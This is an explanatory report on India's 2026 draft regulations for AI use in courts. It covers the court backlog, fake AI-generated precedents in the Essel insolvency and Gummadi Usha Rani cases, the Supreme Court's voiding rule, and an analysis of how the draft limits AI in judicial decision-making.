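# India's 2026 draft rules on artificial intelligence in courts

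## How the draft rules came about

On 3 June 2026 the Supreme Court of India published draft rules for using artificial intelligence (AI) in the country's courts. The Court's AI Committee, a group of judges under Justice P.S. Narasimha, prepared the text and invited the public to comment. The draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* contain 57 regulations and would apply to every court and tribunal in India. They would require courts to look for useful ways to apply AI. Only human judges could decide cases, though they could take AI output as advice.

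The draft is not in force. The comment period closed on 15 July 2026, and by early December no final version had appeared.

### The courts and their backlog

India has a single hierarchy of courts. The Supreme Court in New Delhi is at the top, and its rulings on law bind every other court. The next level consists of 25 High Courts, each the highest court of a state or group of states. Each High Court supervises the district and subordinate courts in its territory, where most cases begin. Specialised tribunals operate alongside this hierarchy, each deciding disputes in one field under a particular statute. The National Company Law Tribunal, for example, handles company insolvency. The draft's definition of "Court" covers all of these, along with statutory commissions that decide disputes.

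Official figures on delay come from the National Judicial Data Grid, an online database of cases filed, decided and pending. When the Supreme Court joined in September 2023, the grid covered all three tiers of courts (Supreme Court of India, 2024), though not the tribunals. The law minister, Arjun Ram Meghwal, gave the grid's latest totals in a July 2026 reply to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament, as Bar and Bench's *26 cases pending in Supreme Court for 30+ years* (2026) reported. The Ministry of Law and Justice (2025) had given Parliament the same count a year earlier.

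| Courts | Pending, 28 July 2025 | Pending, late July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court | 86,844 | 95,936 | +10.5% |
| High Courts | 6,332,256 | about 6,376,000 | +0.7% |
| District and subordinate courts | 46,669,624 | about 49,800,000 | +6.7% |

The backlog therefore grew by some 3.2 million cases in a year, almost all of them in the district courts, which hold nearly nine in ten of the total. Some of these cases are very old. Bar and Bench put the number of district court cases pending for more than 30 years at 81,275. In the Supreme Court more than 10,000 cases had waited over a decade, according to Telangana Today's *More than 5.64 Crore cases pending across Indian courts* (2026). (A crore is ten million, and a lakh is 100,000.)

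Other counts from the same summer differ slightly. *Jammu Kashmir High Court Pendency Rises to 44,551 Cases* (Kashmir Life, 2026) covered a reply to the lower house that put the Supreme Court's backlog at 92,755 cases and the High Courts' at 6.467 million. By mid-November, *7,300 district judiciary posts vacant, 5.8 crore cases pending across India* (Mohanty, 2026) reported more than 58 million pending cases in all. The article gives no source for this total, which would mean faster growth than the official figures show for the previous year.

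Delay on this scale is the main reason AI appeals to the people who run the courts. Much of the work between the filing of a case and its judgment is clerical. Staff check new filings for defects, draw up the daily list of hearings, type out testimony and translate papers between languages. Software can now do a good part of this quickly. Regulation 16 of the draft requires every court to actively seek opportunities to use AI that demonstrably reduces delay, improves access to justice or makes administration more efficient. Anyone who refuses permission for a tool must record the reasons in writing. Chief Justice Surya Kant made a similar case in London two days after the draft came out. Supreme Court Observer's *Order in the Digital Court* (2026) quotes him as saying that such technologies could reduce delays and let judges concentrate on the "inherently human aspects of adjudication".

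It is far less clear how much AI would shorten the queue, and the draft contains no estimate. Cases wait for judges as well as clerks, and Mohanty reports more than 7,300 vacant posts in the district judiciary and nearly 300 in the High Courts. A subheading on the same article gives a much lower figure for the lower courts, more than 2,000, so the exact shortage is uncertain. S.R. Singh, a retired judge of the Allahabad High Court, told Mohanty that the appointments process was at fault, because the file for a single High Court vacancy can take one to three years to pass between the judges who recommend candidates and the government.

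The Supreme Court's record in 2026 also suggests that judges' time is a constraint. The Court sat only part-time in June and early July, and its backlog rose sharply in those two months. In August it returned to a fuller calendar and decided more cases than it received, for the first time since May. Supreme Court Observer's *August 2026* (2026) shows that the backlog fell by 1,079 to 94,639. Transcription and translation software may save judges some hours, but vacancies would still leave courts short of judges.

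### Language models and invented citations

Most of the recent trouble with AI in court has involved large language models, the technology inside chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model is a program that has learned from an enormous body of text which words are likely to follow others. It answers a question one fragment at a time, each time picking a likely continuation of the text so far. Developers train the model further to make its answers useful, and many products connect it to a search engine or a database.

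This way of producing text explains how a model can invent a court ruling. Legal citations follow a rigid pattern. *Shanti Bhushan v Supreme Court of India* (2018), a real decision on the Chief Justice's power to allocate cases, is identified here by two parties, a "v" and a year, and a full citation would add the abbreviated name of a law report and a page number. A model trained on many thousands of citations can assemble a new one that looks entirely right, and nothing in the basic process of generating text checks whether the case exists. The risk is greatest where the training data contains little on the legal point, because no real case then stands out as the likely answer. Connecting the model to a legal database helps a great deal because the system can look the ruling up, but it can still attribute to a real ruling a view that the judges never took.

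Such errors are usually called hallucinations. Regulation 3 of the draft defines hallucination broadly, as output that seems plausible but is "factually incorrect, fabricated, misleading, or unsupported by verifiable data". The definition expressly covers misstating precedents and statutes as well as inventing them. It would therefore include a made-up quotation attributed to a genuine judgment, or a real section of an Act cited with the wrong content.

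Courts are especially vulnerable to this kind of error because their reasoning relies on precedent. Lawyers argue points of law largely by citing earlier rulings, and a district judge must follow a Supreme Court ruling even if it seems wrong. A convincing fake ruling can therefore appear to settle a dispute. If the judge accepts it, it enters a court order, where later readers have some reason to trust it. Chief Justice Kant warned in a November 2026 speech that a fluent and convincing answer in legal research is not necessarily accurate, as Hindustan Times' *Ban on AI neither practicable nor wise, says CJI Surya Kant* (2026) reported.

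### From experiments to a national draft

Indian courts were using AI well before they had national rules for it. Mehta and Nayak (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence In Indian Judiciary*, begin their account with the e-Courts project, a national programme to bring digital technology into the courts, whose first phase ran from 2007 to 2015. AI was introduced later, and by 2026 the Supreme Court was using it to transcribe arguments and translate judgments without an overarching framework to govern that use, as Supreme Court Observer notes.

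The Kerala High Court acted before the Supreme Court, issuing an AI policy in 2025 for the district courts under its supervision. The policy forbids judges to use AI to arrive at findings, reliefs, orders or judgments, which is stricter than the 2026 draft, which lets judges use AI output as advice. The High Court has also made an AI transcription tool, Adalat AI, compulsory across the state for recording witness statements, according to a Hindi-language report by Jagran (2026). The draft similarly limits AI in work close to the judgment and encourages it elsewhere.

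In November 2025 the Supreme Court published a white paper on AI and the judiciary. The paper was not binding, so judges and lawyers outside Kerala still had little firm guidance when several fake precedents came to light in early 2026, one of them in a trial court's own ruling. The Pioneer's *SC releases draft regulations on use of AI in courts* (2026) presents these fake precedents, some of which had influenced judgments, as the main reason regulation had become necessary.

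In its notice of 3 June, the AI Committee calls the text a "preliminary draft" and says that the draft followed "due deliberations and consultation", but does not name anyone it consulted. The committee lists five principles as the foundation: human primacy, transparency, accountability, data protection and judicial independence. Speeding up the courts is not among them, although the body of the draft strongly encourages it.

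### Consultation and present status

The first notice gave the public 17 days, until 20 June, to send comments by email. On 16 June the committee extended the deadline to 15 July, which made the consultation six weeks long. The Supreme Court of India's *Extension of time for submission of views/comments* (2026) cites the response so far and a request from stakeholders for more time.

The Supreme Court Advocates-on-Record Association, which represents the lawyers entitled to file cases in the Supreme Court, was among those who replied. It urged caution in the use of AI in the judicial system, according to LiveLaw's *SCAORA Submits Recommendations On Supreme Court's Draft AI Regulations, Raises Concerns* (2026). On 2 July, before the consultation closed, the Court said that the regulations were under deliberation and that it would notify them in due course, but it set no date. On 13 July, Outlook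 India's *Supreme Court's AI Rules Explained* (2026) still described the Court as drafting the rules.

A month later, on 13 August, the Court declined to hear a petition for judicial guidelines on the use of AI by the Union and state governments, and asked the Union government to consider the petitioner's proposals instead (Shrivastava, 2026, *Supreme Court Declines Plea Seeking Regulation Of AI Use*). The draft likewise does not regulate how governments use AI. It covers only the judicial and administrative work of courts, tribunals and commissions, so it would not apply to a police force that runs facial recognition on a crowd or a ministry that screens benefit claims with an algorithm.

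Chief Justice Kant returned to the subject on 21 November at a legal education conference in Hyderabad. According to Hindustan Times, Kant argued that a ban on AI tools would only drive their use underground, where institutions would have little chance to guide or examine it. Kant also asked the conference's host, CLEA, to develop model rules on disclosing the use of AI in legal work. The Pioneer's *CJI Surya Kant calls for AI disclosure rules* (2026) states that the proposals from the speech were not rules in force. On 24 November, Jagran still referred to "draft rules", and there has been no public sign since then of a revised text or a notification.

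The draft rules would take effect only when notified, which would not happen everywhere at once. Under regulation 1, the Chief Justice of India would choose the starting date for the Supreme Court and announce it in the Official Gazette. The Chief Justice of each High Court would do the same for that court and the courts and tribunals within its jurisdiction, and could set different dates for different provisions. A single regulation could therefore have as many as 26 starting dates across the country, and might protect litigants in one state long before those in another.

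### The ten chapters

Chapter I of the draft contains the definitions and the provisions on scope and commencement. Chapter II sets out general principles, including human primacy, fairness and a presumption in favour of adopting AI. Chapter III lists the permitted and prohibited uses. Chapter IV creates a permanent national regulator at the Supreme Court, called the Apex Body; an AI Committee of judges in the Supreme Court and in every High Court; and an AI Secretariat to support each committee. Chapter V covers oversight, including assessments before approval, yearly audits, an incident database and a duty to disclose the use of AI. Chapter VI governs private suppliers, and Chapter VII covers data protection and cyber security. Chapter VIII requires training for judges, advocates and court staff who have to use AI systems. Chapter IX gives people harmed by a prohibited use a way to complain.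 Chapter X sets out how the regulations relate to other laws, lets a Chief Justice relax most of them for particular cases, and leaves their periodic review to the Supreme Court's AI Committee, which wrote them.

The rules on what AI may and may not do in a court have drawn the most public attention, but they take up only four of the draft's 57 regulations, in Chapter III. The chapters on institutions and oversight account for 24. Much of the draft's practical effect would therefore depend on bodies that do not yet exist and on standards they have yet to write. The Appropriate Authority, which is the Apex Body or an AI Committee depending on the court, would have six months from commencement to prescribe the standard form for assessing a new tool. AI systems already in use in the courts could wait up to a year for their first review.

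## Fake precedents in court orders

In 2026 the Supreme Court dealt with two cases in which a court or tribunal had relied on fake precedents in its own order. Justice Narasimha, who leads the committee behind the draft, and Justice Alok Aradhe heard both. On 2 July, a month after the draft came out, they ruled that a decision is void if any fake precedent enters it, even if the result was right on other grounds.

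### The guarantee dispute

The July case arose from a credit line of Rs 200 crore (two billion rupees) that Jammu and Kashmir Bank gave to Pan India Utilities Distribution Company in December 2013. Essel Infraprojects, a company in the same group as the borrower, guaranteed the loan and mortgaged a large plot of land at Gorai in Mumbai. By early 2019 the borrower had failed to repay about Rs 70 crore, and the bank claimed Rs 87.43 crore from Essel, including interest and charges.

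Essel replied that it was no longer the guarantor because the guarantee had moved with the Gorai land. In 2014 the Bombay High Court had approved a restructuring that moved the land to one group company and then, through a merger, to another. Essel also relied on a 2017 letter renewing the loan, in which the bank asked the new owner of the land for a guarantee and did not mention Essel's. The bank answered that the guarantee was separate from the land and that the letter left the existing terms unchanged.

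On 28 August 2024, in *Jammu and Kashmir Bank Limited v. Essel Infraprojects Limited*, a two-member bench of the National Company Law Tribunal in Mumbai granted the bank's request to open insolvency proceedings against Essel. Such an order suspends the company's directors and puts an outside professional in charge. Six times in the order, the bench states a conclusion, names a Supreme Court ruling that supports it, and quotes a passage from that ruling.

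The table gives the point each ruling supported and what the Supreme Court found when it looked the ruling up two years later. "SCC" stands for Supreme Court Cases, a series of law reports.

| Ruling the tribunal cited | Point it supported | What the Supreme Court found |
|---|---|---|
| *State Bank of India v. Shree Ram Urban Infrastructure*, 2020 SCC OnLine SC 341 | The guarantee stayed in force although the 2017 letter did not mention it | Wrong case name (the citation belongs to *M. Subramaniam v. S. Janaki*) and a non-existent passage |
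| *Everest Kento Cylinders v. Union of India*, (2015) 2 SCC 1 | Asking for a second guarantee does not cancel the first | Correct citation, non-existent passage |
| *ICICI Bank v. Urban Infrastructure Real Estate*, (2019) 16 SCC 528 | A guarantee survives a corporate restructuring | Non-existent ruling |
| *V.S. Dempo & Co. v. Reliance Communications*, (2021) 10 SCC 176 | A petition can succeed without stating the date of default | Non-existent ruling |
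| *Canara Bank v. N.G. Subbaraya Setty*, (2018) 16 SCC 228 | A secured lender keeps its rights when mortgaged property changes hands | Correct citation, non-existent passage |
| *Sarbjit Singh v. Union Bank of India*, (2022) 7 SCC 464 | A general power of attorney lets a bank official file the petition | Non-existent ruling |

All six favoured the bank, and each answered one of Essel's objections almost exactly. The wording of the passages was another warning sign. One begins "The Court emphasized that a general corporate guarantee remains enforceable", phrasing more usual in a summary of a ruling than in the ruling itself. Looking up the references would have shown that three led nowhere and a fourth led to a case with a different name. The quotations from *Everest Kento* and *Canara Bank* were harder to catch because the cases are real, and only a reader who searched the full judgments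 would have found that the quoted words were not there.

The tribunal relied on the guarantee deed as well as these authorities to decide the central question of whether the guarantee survived the restructuring. It quoted the deed at length and treated it as an independent agreement between Essel and the bank.

### How the citations survived an appeal

Pooja Ramesh Singh, one of Essel's suspended directors, appealed to the National Company Law Appellate Tribunal, which dismissed the appeal on 11 September 2025. The appellate tribunal based its own decision on clause 8 of the deed, under which the guarantee would continue even if Essel merged with another company. But when it described the decision under appeal, it listed all six authorities by name without noting any problem with them, so the fake precedents now appeared in both tribunals' orders.

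Singh then went to the Supreme Court, which issued a stay order on 22 September 2025, according to the insolvency regulator IBBI's page *Essel Infraprojects Limited*. Singh's lawyer, Madhavi Divan, opened by telling the judges that the citations were fake and "probably AI-generated". In May 2026 the Court called for an affidavit listing the disputed citations, according to Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist who keeps a public database of such cases.

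The bank then stated in its own affidavit that its lawyers had not cited the six rulings and that the tribunal had found them through its own research. By the time the Supreme Court of India ruled in *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd. & Anr* (2026), nobody disputed that the material was false, and the judges had checked each citation independently.

The Court treated AI as the source but did not identify a tool or a user, and its judgment includes no explanation from the tribunal's members. Charlotin's entry, which predates the ruling, lists a judge as the user and marks the use of AI as alleged. AI is by far the most likely explanation, since real case names with invented contents are typical of language model output.

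The Court explained that the appellate tribunal missed the problem because courts "implicitly trust lawyers" on precedents, and verifying every one would be a hardship. This reasonably explains how a lawyer's fake citation gets past a busy judge, but it fits this case poorly. The appellate tribunal had trusted another bench, and on the bank's evidence no lawyer had supplied the citations.

### The rule that such decisions are void

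The Court did not consider whether the guarantee deed was enough to support the order without the six authorities. Appeal courts often uphold a decision with flawed reasoning if the result is right, but the judges declined to do so here. They compared fake precedents to methyl isocyanate, the gas that killed thousands of people in Bhopal in 1984: "invisible, insidious, and catastrophic by the time anyone notices".

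The judges held that a decision relying on fake or hallucinated AI-generated precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law". If even "an iota" of such material played a part, a higher court must set the decision aside, whether or not the material affected the result. They cited the integrity of adjudication as their reason. They added that the ruling does not restrict the rightful use of AI and concerns only fake material that someone presents or relies on as precedent.

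Several questions remain about how far the rule extends:

- **Orders that nobody appeals.** If such a decision is no decision at all, it should have no effect from the day a judge signs it. But the Court also held that such decisions "are to be set aside", which implies that they stand until a court acts. SCC Online's *Supreme Court*, a law publisher's note on the case, combines the two ideas, describing the decision as void in law and as warranting its setting aside. A company that has already gone through insolvency under a tainted order would need to know which is correct.
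- **Invented statutes.** In a footnote, the judges describe an English case in which a law firm's software made up a quotation from a statute. Their rule is about precedents, so a judge who relied on an invented section of an Act might fall outside it.
- **Ordinary mistakes.** Typists get case names and page numbers wrong too. When one iota is enough to void an order, a court has to decide whether a bad citation is a hallucination or a slip, and the judgment contains no test for telling them apart.
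- **Fake rulings that the judge rejects.** A judge may record that a lawyer cited a fake ruling and then refuse to follow it. On a literal reading that material has entered the process, though it would be perverse to void an order in which the judge caught the fake.

The rule also treats lawyers and judges differently. An advocate who cites AI-generated precedents without verifying them commits misconduct, while a judge who relies on a fake one commits "a serious lapse". The Court wrote that accountability must have consequences and directed the Bar Council of India, which regulates advocates, to form a committee on discipline. It gave no similar direction about judges or tribunal members, although the bench itself appears to have made the error in this case.

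### Gummadi Usha Rani

The judges had used stronger language in February, in a case that is still unresolved. The case arose from a suit for an injunction in Andhra Pradesh, in which the trial court had sent a lawyer, known as an advocate commissioner, to record the physical features of a property. The defendants objected to the commissioner's report. On 19 August 2025 the trial court rejected their objections, relying on four rulings that do not exist.

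The defendants noticed and went to the Andhra Pradesh High Court. The court agreed that AI had generated the rulings but accepted that the junior civil judge had made the error in good faith, according to *Use of AI-Generated Non-Existent Judgments Amounts to Judicial Misconduct* (Nidhi, 2026). It told trial courts that use AI tools to remain vigilant and apply their own minds (quoted in Verdictum, 2026). It then considered the objections on their merits and upheld the trial court's decision on 21 January 2026.

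The defendants took the case to the Supreme Court. In its order of 27 February in *Gummadi Usha Rani & Anr. v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao & Anr* (2026), the court said it was concerned with the process of adjudication, not the merits of the decision. It declared that a decision based on fake judgments is not an error in decision-making but "a misconduct", and that legal consequences would follow. The judges barred the trial court from proceeding on the commissioner's report in the meantime. They also sought the views of the government's two senior law officers and the Bar Council, and appointed the senior advocate Shyam Divan to assist them.

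*Use Of AI-Generated Fake Judgments* (Shrivastava, 2026) reports that at a hearing on 5 May the bench urged the Bar Council to set up an expert committee but passed no formal order. It says a litigant had cited the four rulings, whereas the February order refers to the trial court "deploying" them, so their origin is uncertain here too. The judges also remarked that hallucinations were inevitable because India has no sovereign language models and the algorithms in use may be open-source. This explanation is weak because models invent citations as a result of how they generate text, and a model built and owned by an Indian institution could do the same.

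The bench adjourned the case to 26 May. No ruling appears to have followed, so the February order remains the latest in the case. The Court has not yet given its promised answer on "consequences and accountability". The restriction on the commissioner's report was to last until the Court disposed of the petition.

The Andhra Pradesh High Court found the fake rulings, disregarded them and decided the point itself on the basis of real law. In the company case, the appellate tribunal repeated the fake rulings without noticing them. The July judgment does not mention the High Court's approach, but its wording is hard to reconcile with that approach, because if the trial court's order was no decision at all, the High Court had nothing to uphold.

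### What the rule costs

On 2 July the Supreme Court set aside both tribunals' orders in the guarantee dispute, expressed no view on the merits and sent the bank's petition back to the company law tribunal, to be decided preferably within two weeks. Two new members heard the petition and gave their decision, the National Company Law Tribunal's *Jammu And Kashmir Bank Limited v. Essel Infraprojects Limited* (2026), on 24 August, 53 days after the Supreme Court's order. As in 2024, the tribunal opened insolvency proceedings against Essel, and it appointed the same interim professional.

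The new order reaches that result from the documents, without any of the six authorities. The members found that clauses 2, 8, 9 and 11 of the deed created an independent guarantee that would last until the loan was repaid. Clause 9 made the guarantee additional to any other security, so the argument about the 2017 letter failed. The power of attorney expressly authorised the bank's official to bring recovery proceedings. The guarantee was payable on demand, so the date of default was 29 October 2019, when the bank made its demand.

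The rule therefore meant that the bank needed a second hearing to win the same order. The 53 days were a direct result of the fake citations, but the citations cannot be blamed for the full two years between the orders, since Singh had appealed on other grounds and might have gone to the Supreme Court anyway. A less visible result is that the Supreme Court never decided whether the guarantee had survived, so Essel's side can take the same question through the appeals again. The members who wrote the 2024 order faced none of these consequences.

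The rehearing did give Essel a reasoned answer to its arguments. Its lawyers argued that the 2017 letter had replaced the original bargain or released the guarantor, and cited three precedents under the Indian Contract Act. The new members examined each precedent and explained why it did not help Essel. The findings in the 2024 order contain no such discussion. A losing party has a legitimate interest in knowing that the bench weighed its case against real law, and it has good reason to doubt the rest of a bench's work if the bench quotes a ruling it has never read.

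A strict rule also has a practical advantage, since an automatic penalty avoids the question of how much a fake citation influenced the judge. Nobody can reliably reconstruct that, and a judge defending an order would always be tempted to call the citation superfluous. But the rule may also tempt litigants who expect to lose to plant a fake citation, because if the order repeats it, they could later have the order undone on that ground. Lawyers risk discipline for trying this, while people who represent themselves have less to fear.

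A narrower rule could keep most of the benefit. The higher court would give the tainted reasoning no weight and, if the record allowed, decide the matter afresh, as the Andhra Pradesh High Court did. It would send the case back only if it needed new evidence or further findings. In the guarantee dispute, this would probably have spared the parties a rehearing, because the facts were largely agreed and the argument was about documents. But it would also have added to the work of a Supreme Court with some 95,000 pending cases.

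It is too early to tell whether the strict voiding rule deters anyone. In October 2026, three months after the ruling, another set of apparently AI-generated judgments reached the Supreme Court in a compilation of cases that one side had submitted. LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Flags AI-Generated Fake Judgments In Compilation Filed By Party* (2026) quotes the Court as calling it an "undesirable incident". The lawyer responsible tried to blame the clients, according to Thyagarajan's *Supreme Court laments lawyer blaming client for AI-generated fake judgments*. One incident is weak evidence that the rule has failed, and the rule is aimed more at judges' orders than at lawyers' filings.

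### How many cases there are

Charlotin's database is the usual source for the scale of the problem. The legal technology vendor Vaquill reported that the database contained 2,184 cases worldwide on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States. The remaining 692 cover all other countries, so India's total must be far lower than that.

There were about two such cases a week worldwide before spring 2025 and two or three a day by the end of that year, according to the blog Law and Other Things. The database grew by 786 entries between 8 May and 10 October 2026, or about five a day, though some of these may be older decisions that Charlotin added late.

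These figures count decisions in which a court noticed the problem and wrote about it. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes cases where the court found or implied that a party used hallucinated material, but not those where this was merely alleged. It also includes some judicial decisions where the use of AI is alleged but unconfirmed. The database leaves out fake citations that nobody detected, and the large American share may partly reflect how easy American court records are to search.

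Few of the cases in the database involve judges. Among the 50 most recent on 8 May, people without a lawyer were responsible for 28 and lawyers for 18. Three involved a judge or an arbitrator, including *Pooja Ramesh Singh*, the only Indian case in the group. Higher courts also undid the other two decisions. The Supreme Court of Georgia, in the United States, vacated a trial court's order and sent the case back, and a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on non-existent authorities.

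The number of judges may be low partly because of how people discover fake citations. A lawyer's filing goes to an opponent, who has good reason to check it, and then to a judge. A judge's own research usually first appears in the final order, when only a party willing to pay for an appeal has much reason to look up the citations.

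## The ban on AI deciding cases

Press reports made the draft sound like a complete ban on AI in judicial decisions. Outlook India ran a headline that India wants AI in courts "But Not In Judicial Decisions". Bakshi (2026), in *Supreme Court Publishes Draft Regulations On AI Use In Judiciary, Invites Feedback*, wrote that the regulations seek to prohibit using AI to reach decisions. Bar and Bench's *Lawyers can use AI if...Supreme Court releases draft regulations* listed deciding cases and passing sentences among the things AI cannot do. The Pioneer said that using AI to reach judicial outcomes is "strictly forbidden", but also quoted the regulation, which rules out reaching an outcome through algorithmic decision-making "alone".

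The draft rules would bar judges from leaving a decision to AI, but would let them ask AI what the decision should be.

### The wording of the ban

The Supreme Court of India's draft spreads the ban over five provisions. Regulation 4 states the general principle of human primacy. AI must remain "strictly subservient to human judgment and judicial authority", may only assist, and may not supplant or compromise a judge's independent exercise of authority. Only judicial officers hold the "ultimate authority" over law, fact and justice. Regulation 4 does not stop AI from contributing at an earlier stage, just as a law clerk can draft a judgment for a judge without holding the ultimate authority.

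The proviso to regulation 16(1) limits the draft's presumption in favour of AI in two ways. Tools that assist courts may not replace humans "as far as decision-making is concerned", and courts may not use them for "dispute-outcome prediction". On a literal reading, the first limit applies to court staff as well as judges, so a person must stay in charge when a registry returns a petition as defective. This is hard to reconcile with regulation 8, which exempts certified administrative tools from checks on each output.

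The draft does not define outcome prediction. The limit on it applies to tools that assist in court processes, so it probably does not stop a law firm from estimating a client's chances. Regulation 20 does not list outcome prediction as a prohibited use, so the complaint procedure in regulation 52, which covers only the listed uses, does not apply to it.

Under regulation 20(1)(b), the core of the ban, algorithmic decision-making "alone" may not produce a judgment, an order or a finding of fact or law, and none of these may rest "solely" on AI-generated material. The draft defines algorithmic decision-making broadly, as using an algorithm's output, in whole or in part, to inform, recommend or arrive at a decision. This covers even a judge's use of an AI search tool to find a helpful precedent. The word "alone" limits the clause to decisions to which nothing but an algorithm's output contributed.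 Without it, the clause would have banned AI legal research, which regulation 19 permits.

The draft rules could easily have avoided this problem by allowing AI to inform a decision and banning it only from recommending or arriving at one. Their definition separates these three uses, but the clause treats them alike.

The draft also leaves unclear how much a human must contribute. A judge who reads the pleadings, reads an AI-written judgment, agrees with it and signs has relied on something besides AI. The clause ends by requiring that the human judicial authority be "determinative", and the signature formally satisfies that. A higher court might demand evidence of real deliberation, though the draft gives it no test to apply.

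Regulation 20(1)(c) forbids AI to "perform the function of adjudication or sentencing" without a human in the loop. Taken literally, this implies that AI may perform that function if a human is in the loop, which is hard to reconcile with regulation 4. The rest of the clause narrows this by making AI output on such questions advisory only and subject to "independent judicial evaluation". So a tool could recommend five years in prison, and a judge could impose five years after considering the recommendation. The draft leaves open whether independent evaluation means forming a view before seeing the AI's output or only checking the output afterwards.

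The broadest wording is in regulation 20(1)(i), which bans any use that "may compromise" the confidentiality of judicial deliberations or the independence of decision-making, so the possibility of harm is enough. Confidentiality is easier to apply than independence. A judge who pastes a draft judgment into a public chatbot sends it to a company's servers. Ho and Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, point out that switching off training on the text does not stop the company from keeping it for abuse review or personalisation. They also raise the possibility that an AI company with a case before the judge could use the judge's prompts to adjust its litigation strategy.

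Clause (c) allows AI to advise judges, but clause (i) rules out uses that "may compromise" their independence. If a machine's suggestion can sway a judge, clause (i) takes away most of what clause (c) permits. The drafters can hardly have intended this, because Regulation 26 directs the Apex Body's Judicial Committee to "innovate, develop and deploy AI tools to assist in adjudication", and Regulation 29 gives the Case and Data Management Committee nearly the same task. These tools might only research and summarise, but neither regulation limits them to that, and the draft's definition of an adjudicatory function includes passing orders on the merits and pronouncing sentences.

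### Nine "absolute" prohibitions

Regulation 20 describes its nine prohibitions as "absolute and non-derogable", and no authority may relax them. However, five of the nine contain a condition or an exception.

| Clause | Prohibited use | Condition or exception |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Using personal data to train, test or refine an AI system | Allowed with the Appropriate Authority's prior approval and, where it applies, in compliance with data protection law |
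| (b) | Reaching a judicial outcome through algorithmic decision-making or AI-generated material | Prohibited only if AI is the sole basis |
| (c) | AI performing adjudication or sentencing | Allowed with a human-in-the-loop, as advice that a judge evaluates independently |
| (d) | Risk scoring for any purpose | None |
| (e) | Undisclosed, opaque or unexplainable AI in a process that may materially affect a party's rights or liberty | None |
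| (f) | Predicting, profiling or inferring the future conduct of parties, accused persons, witnesses or lawyers | None |
| (g) | Surveillance or continuous monitoring of judges, advocates, litigants or others | Allowed where a law specifically authorises it |
| (h) | Submitting AI output to a court as an independent source of evidence | Allowed with full disclosure that AI generated it |
| (i) | Any use that may compromise the confidentiality of deliberations or judicial independence | None |

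The word "absolute" can still have meaning for some of these prohibitions. For example, no Chief Justice could exempt a busy traffic court from the condition in clause (c) and let a machine pass sentence with nobody checking. Clause (a) is harder to reconcile with the word, because the Appropriate Authority can lift that prohibition by giving its approval, yet regulation 20 bars the same authority, among others, from relaxing any prohibition.

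Clauses (d), (e) and (f), on risk scores, unexplainable systems and behaviour prediction, have no exceptions, so the draft restricts some of the inputs to a decision more tightly than advice on the decision itself. A judge could ask an approved tool how long a sentence should be, but not how likely the offender is to commit another crime.

### One eviction suit, four kinds of help

Suppose a landlord sues to evict a tenant for unpaid rent, and the tenant answers that the landlord had accepted late payments for years. The trial judge uses an AI tool for more and more of the work.

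A trial judge might at first ask an AI tool only to find rulings on whether a landlord who accepts late rent gives up the right to evict. Regulation 19 permits legal research and precedent retrieval if the Appropriate Authority has approved the tool in writing and a nominated officer supervises it. American federal judges also use AI mostly for legal research. In a survey described in Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026), 30% used it for this and 15.5% for reviewing documents. The trial judge would still need to look up every ruling, because under the July judgment of India's Supreme Court a single fake one would make the order void.

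Suppose a judge in a rent dispute has an AI tool summarise 400 pages of receipts, messages and testimony. Regulation 19 permits document summarisation. But if the judge reads only the summary, a finding that the landlord accepted late rent eleven times would rest "solely" on AI-generated information, which clause (b) prohibits. The draft has no rule on how much of the record a judge must read.

Omissions are a danger here. Ho and Martin asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to analyse objections to the repeal of American environmental regulations. In 18 minutes, it searched a file of 88,800 public comments and wrote a structured memorandum with quotations and page references. When Ho and Martin inspected its steps, they found that it had retrieved only the top ten results for each search. A judge who saw only the memorandum could not have known what was missing.

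Suppose a judge in a tenancy case asks an AI tool who should win. Nothing on the regulation 19 list resembles this use, so it would need specific written approval, with reasons. Once approved, it falls under clause (c), and the judge may treat the answer as advice. But the proviso to regulation 16 bans outcome prediction, and whether the tool gives advice ("the tenant should win") or a prediction ("the tenant will probably win") may depend only on how the prompt is worded.

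Finally, a judge might have the tool write the reasons. Bar and Bench lists drafting assistance among the permitted uses, but Regulation 19 covers only prescribed formats, notices, summons and administrative documents, so a reasoned judgment would again need specific approval. Regulation 20 does not forbid this use if the judge has already reached the outcome. But the draft defines an outcome to include every finding of fact or law, and a long judgment contains dozens of small ones. If the tool writes that a receipt is genuine or that a witness contradicted herself, and the judge never considered the point, AI alone has decided it.

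The draft rules treat a judge who decides a case and then asks AI to write the reasons the same as one who gets both the decision and the reasons from AI. The first judge is getting help expressing a conclusion, while the second reads a fluent argument for one side before thinking about the other.

### Earlier practice in India

In March 2023, three years before the draft, Justice Anoop Chitkara of the Punjab and Haryana High Court asked ChatGPT about the law on bail where the attackers had acted with cruelty. He was hearing a bail application from a man accused of taking part in a fatal assault. He reproduced the chatbot's answer in his order and refused bail. He added that the reference to ChatGPT was only meant to give a broader picture of bail law and expressed no opinion on the merits of the case.

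The Delhi High Court was more sceptical that August, in a trademark case brought by the shoemaker Christian Louboutin. The company's lawyers had submitted ChatGPT's answers as evidence of its designs' reputation. Justice Prathiba M. Singh held that courts could not decide legal or factual issues on the basis of such answers, and that the tool was useful at best for preliminary understanding or research.

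The draft is more permissive than the Delhi ruling because it would let a judge take advice from AI on the outcome of a case. It would treat the Punjab and Haryana query as legal research, for which the judge would need an approved tool.

American judges have made similar experiments. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that the law professor Eric Posner described one in a lecture. A federal appellate judge had asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. The judge disclosed the query and found the answer helpful, though the case was decided on another issue. A ban that applies only when AI is the sole basis for a decision would never cover a case like this or like the 2023 bail order, because the judge can always cite other grounds.

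Jagran reports that many judges now rely on AI for dictating orders and research, while the Supreme Court's own research assistant, SUPACE, is still experimental.

### The case for keeping the decision human

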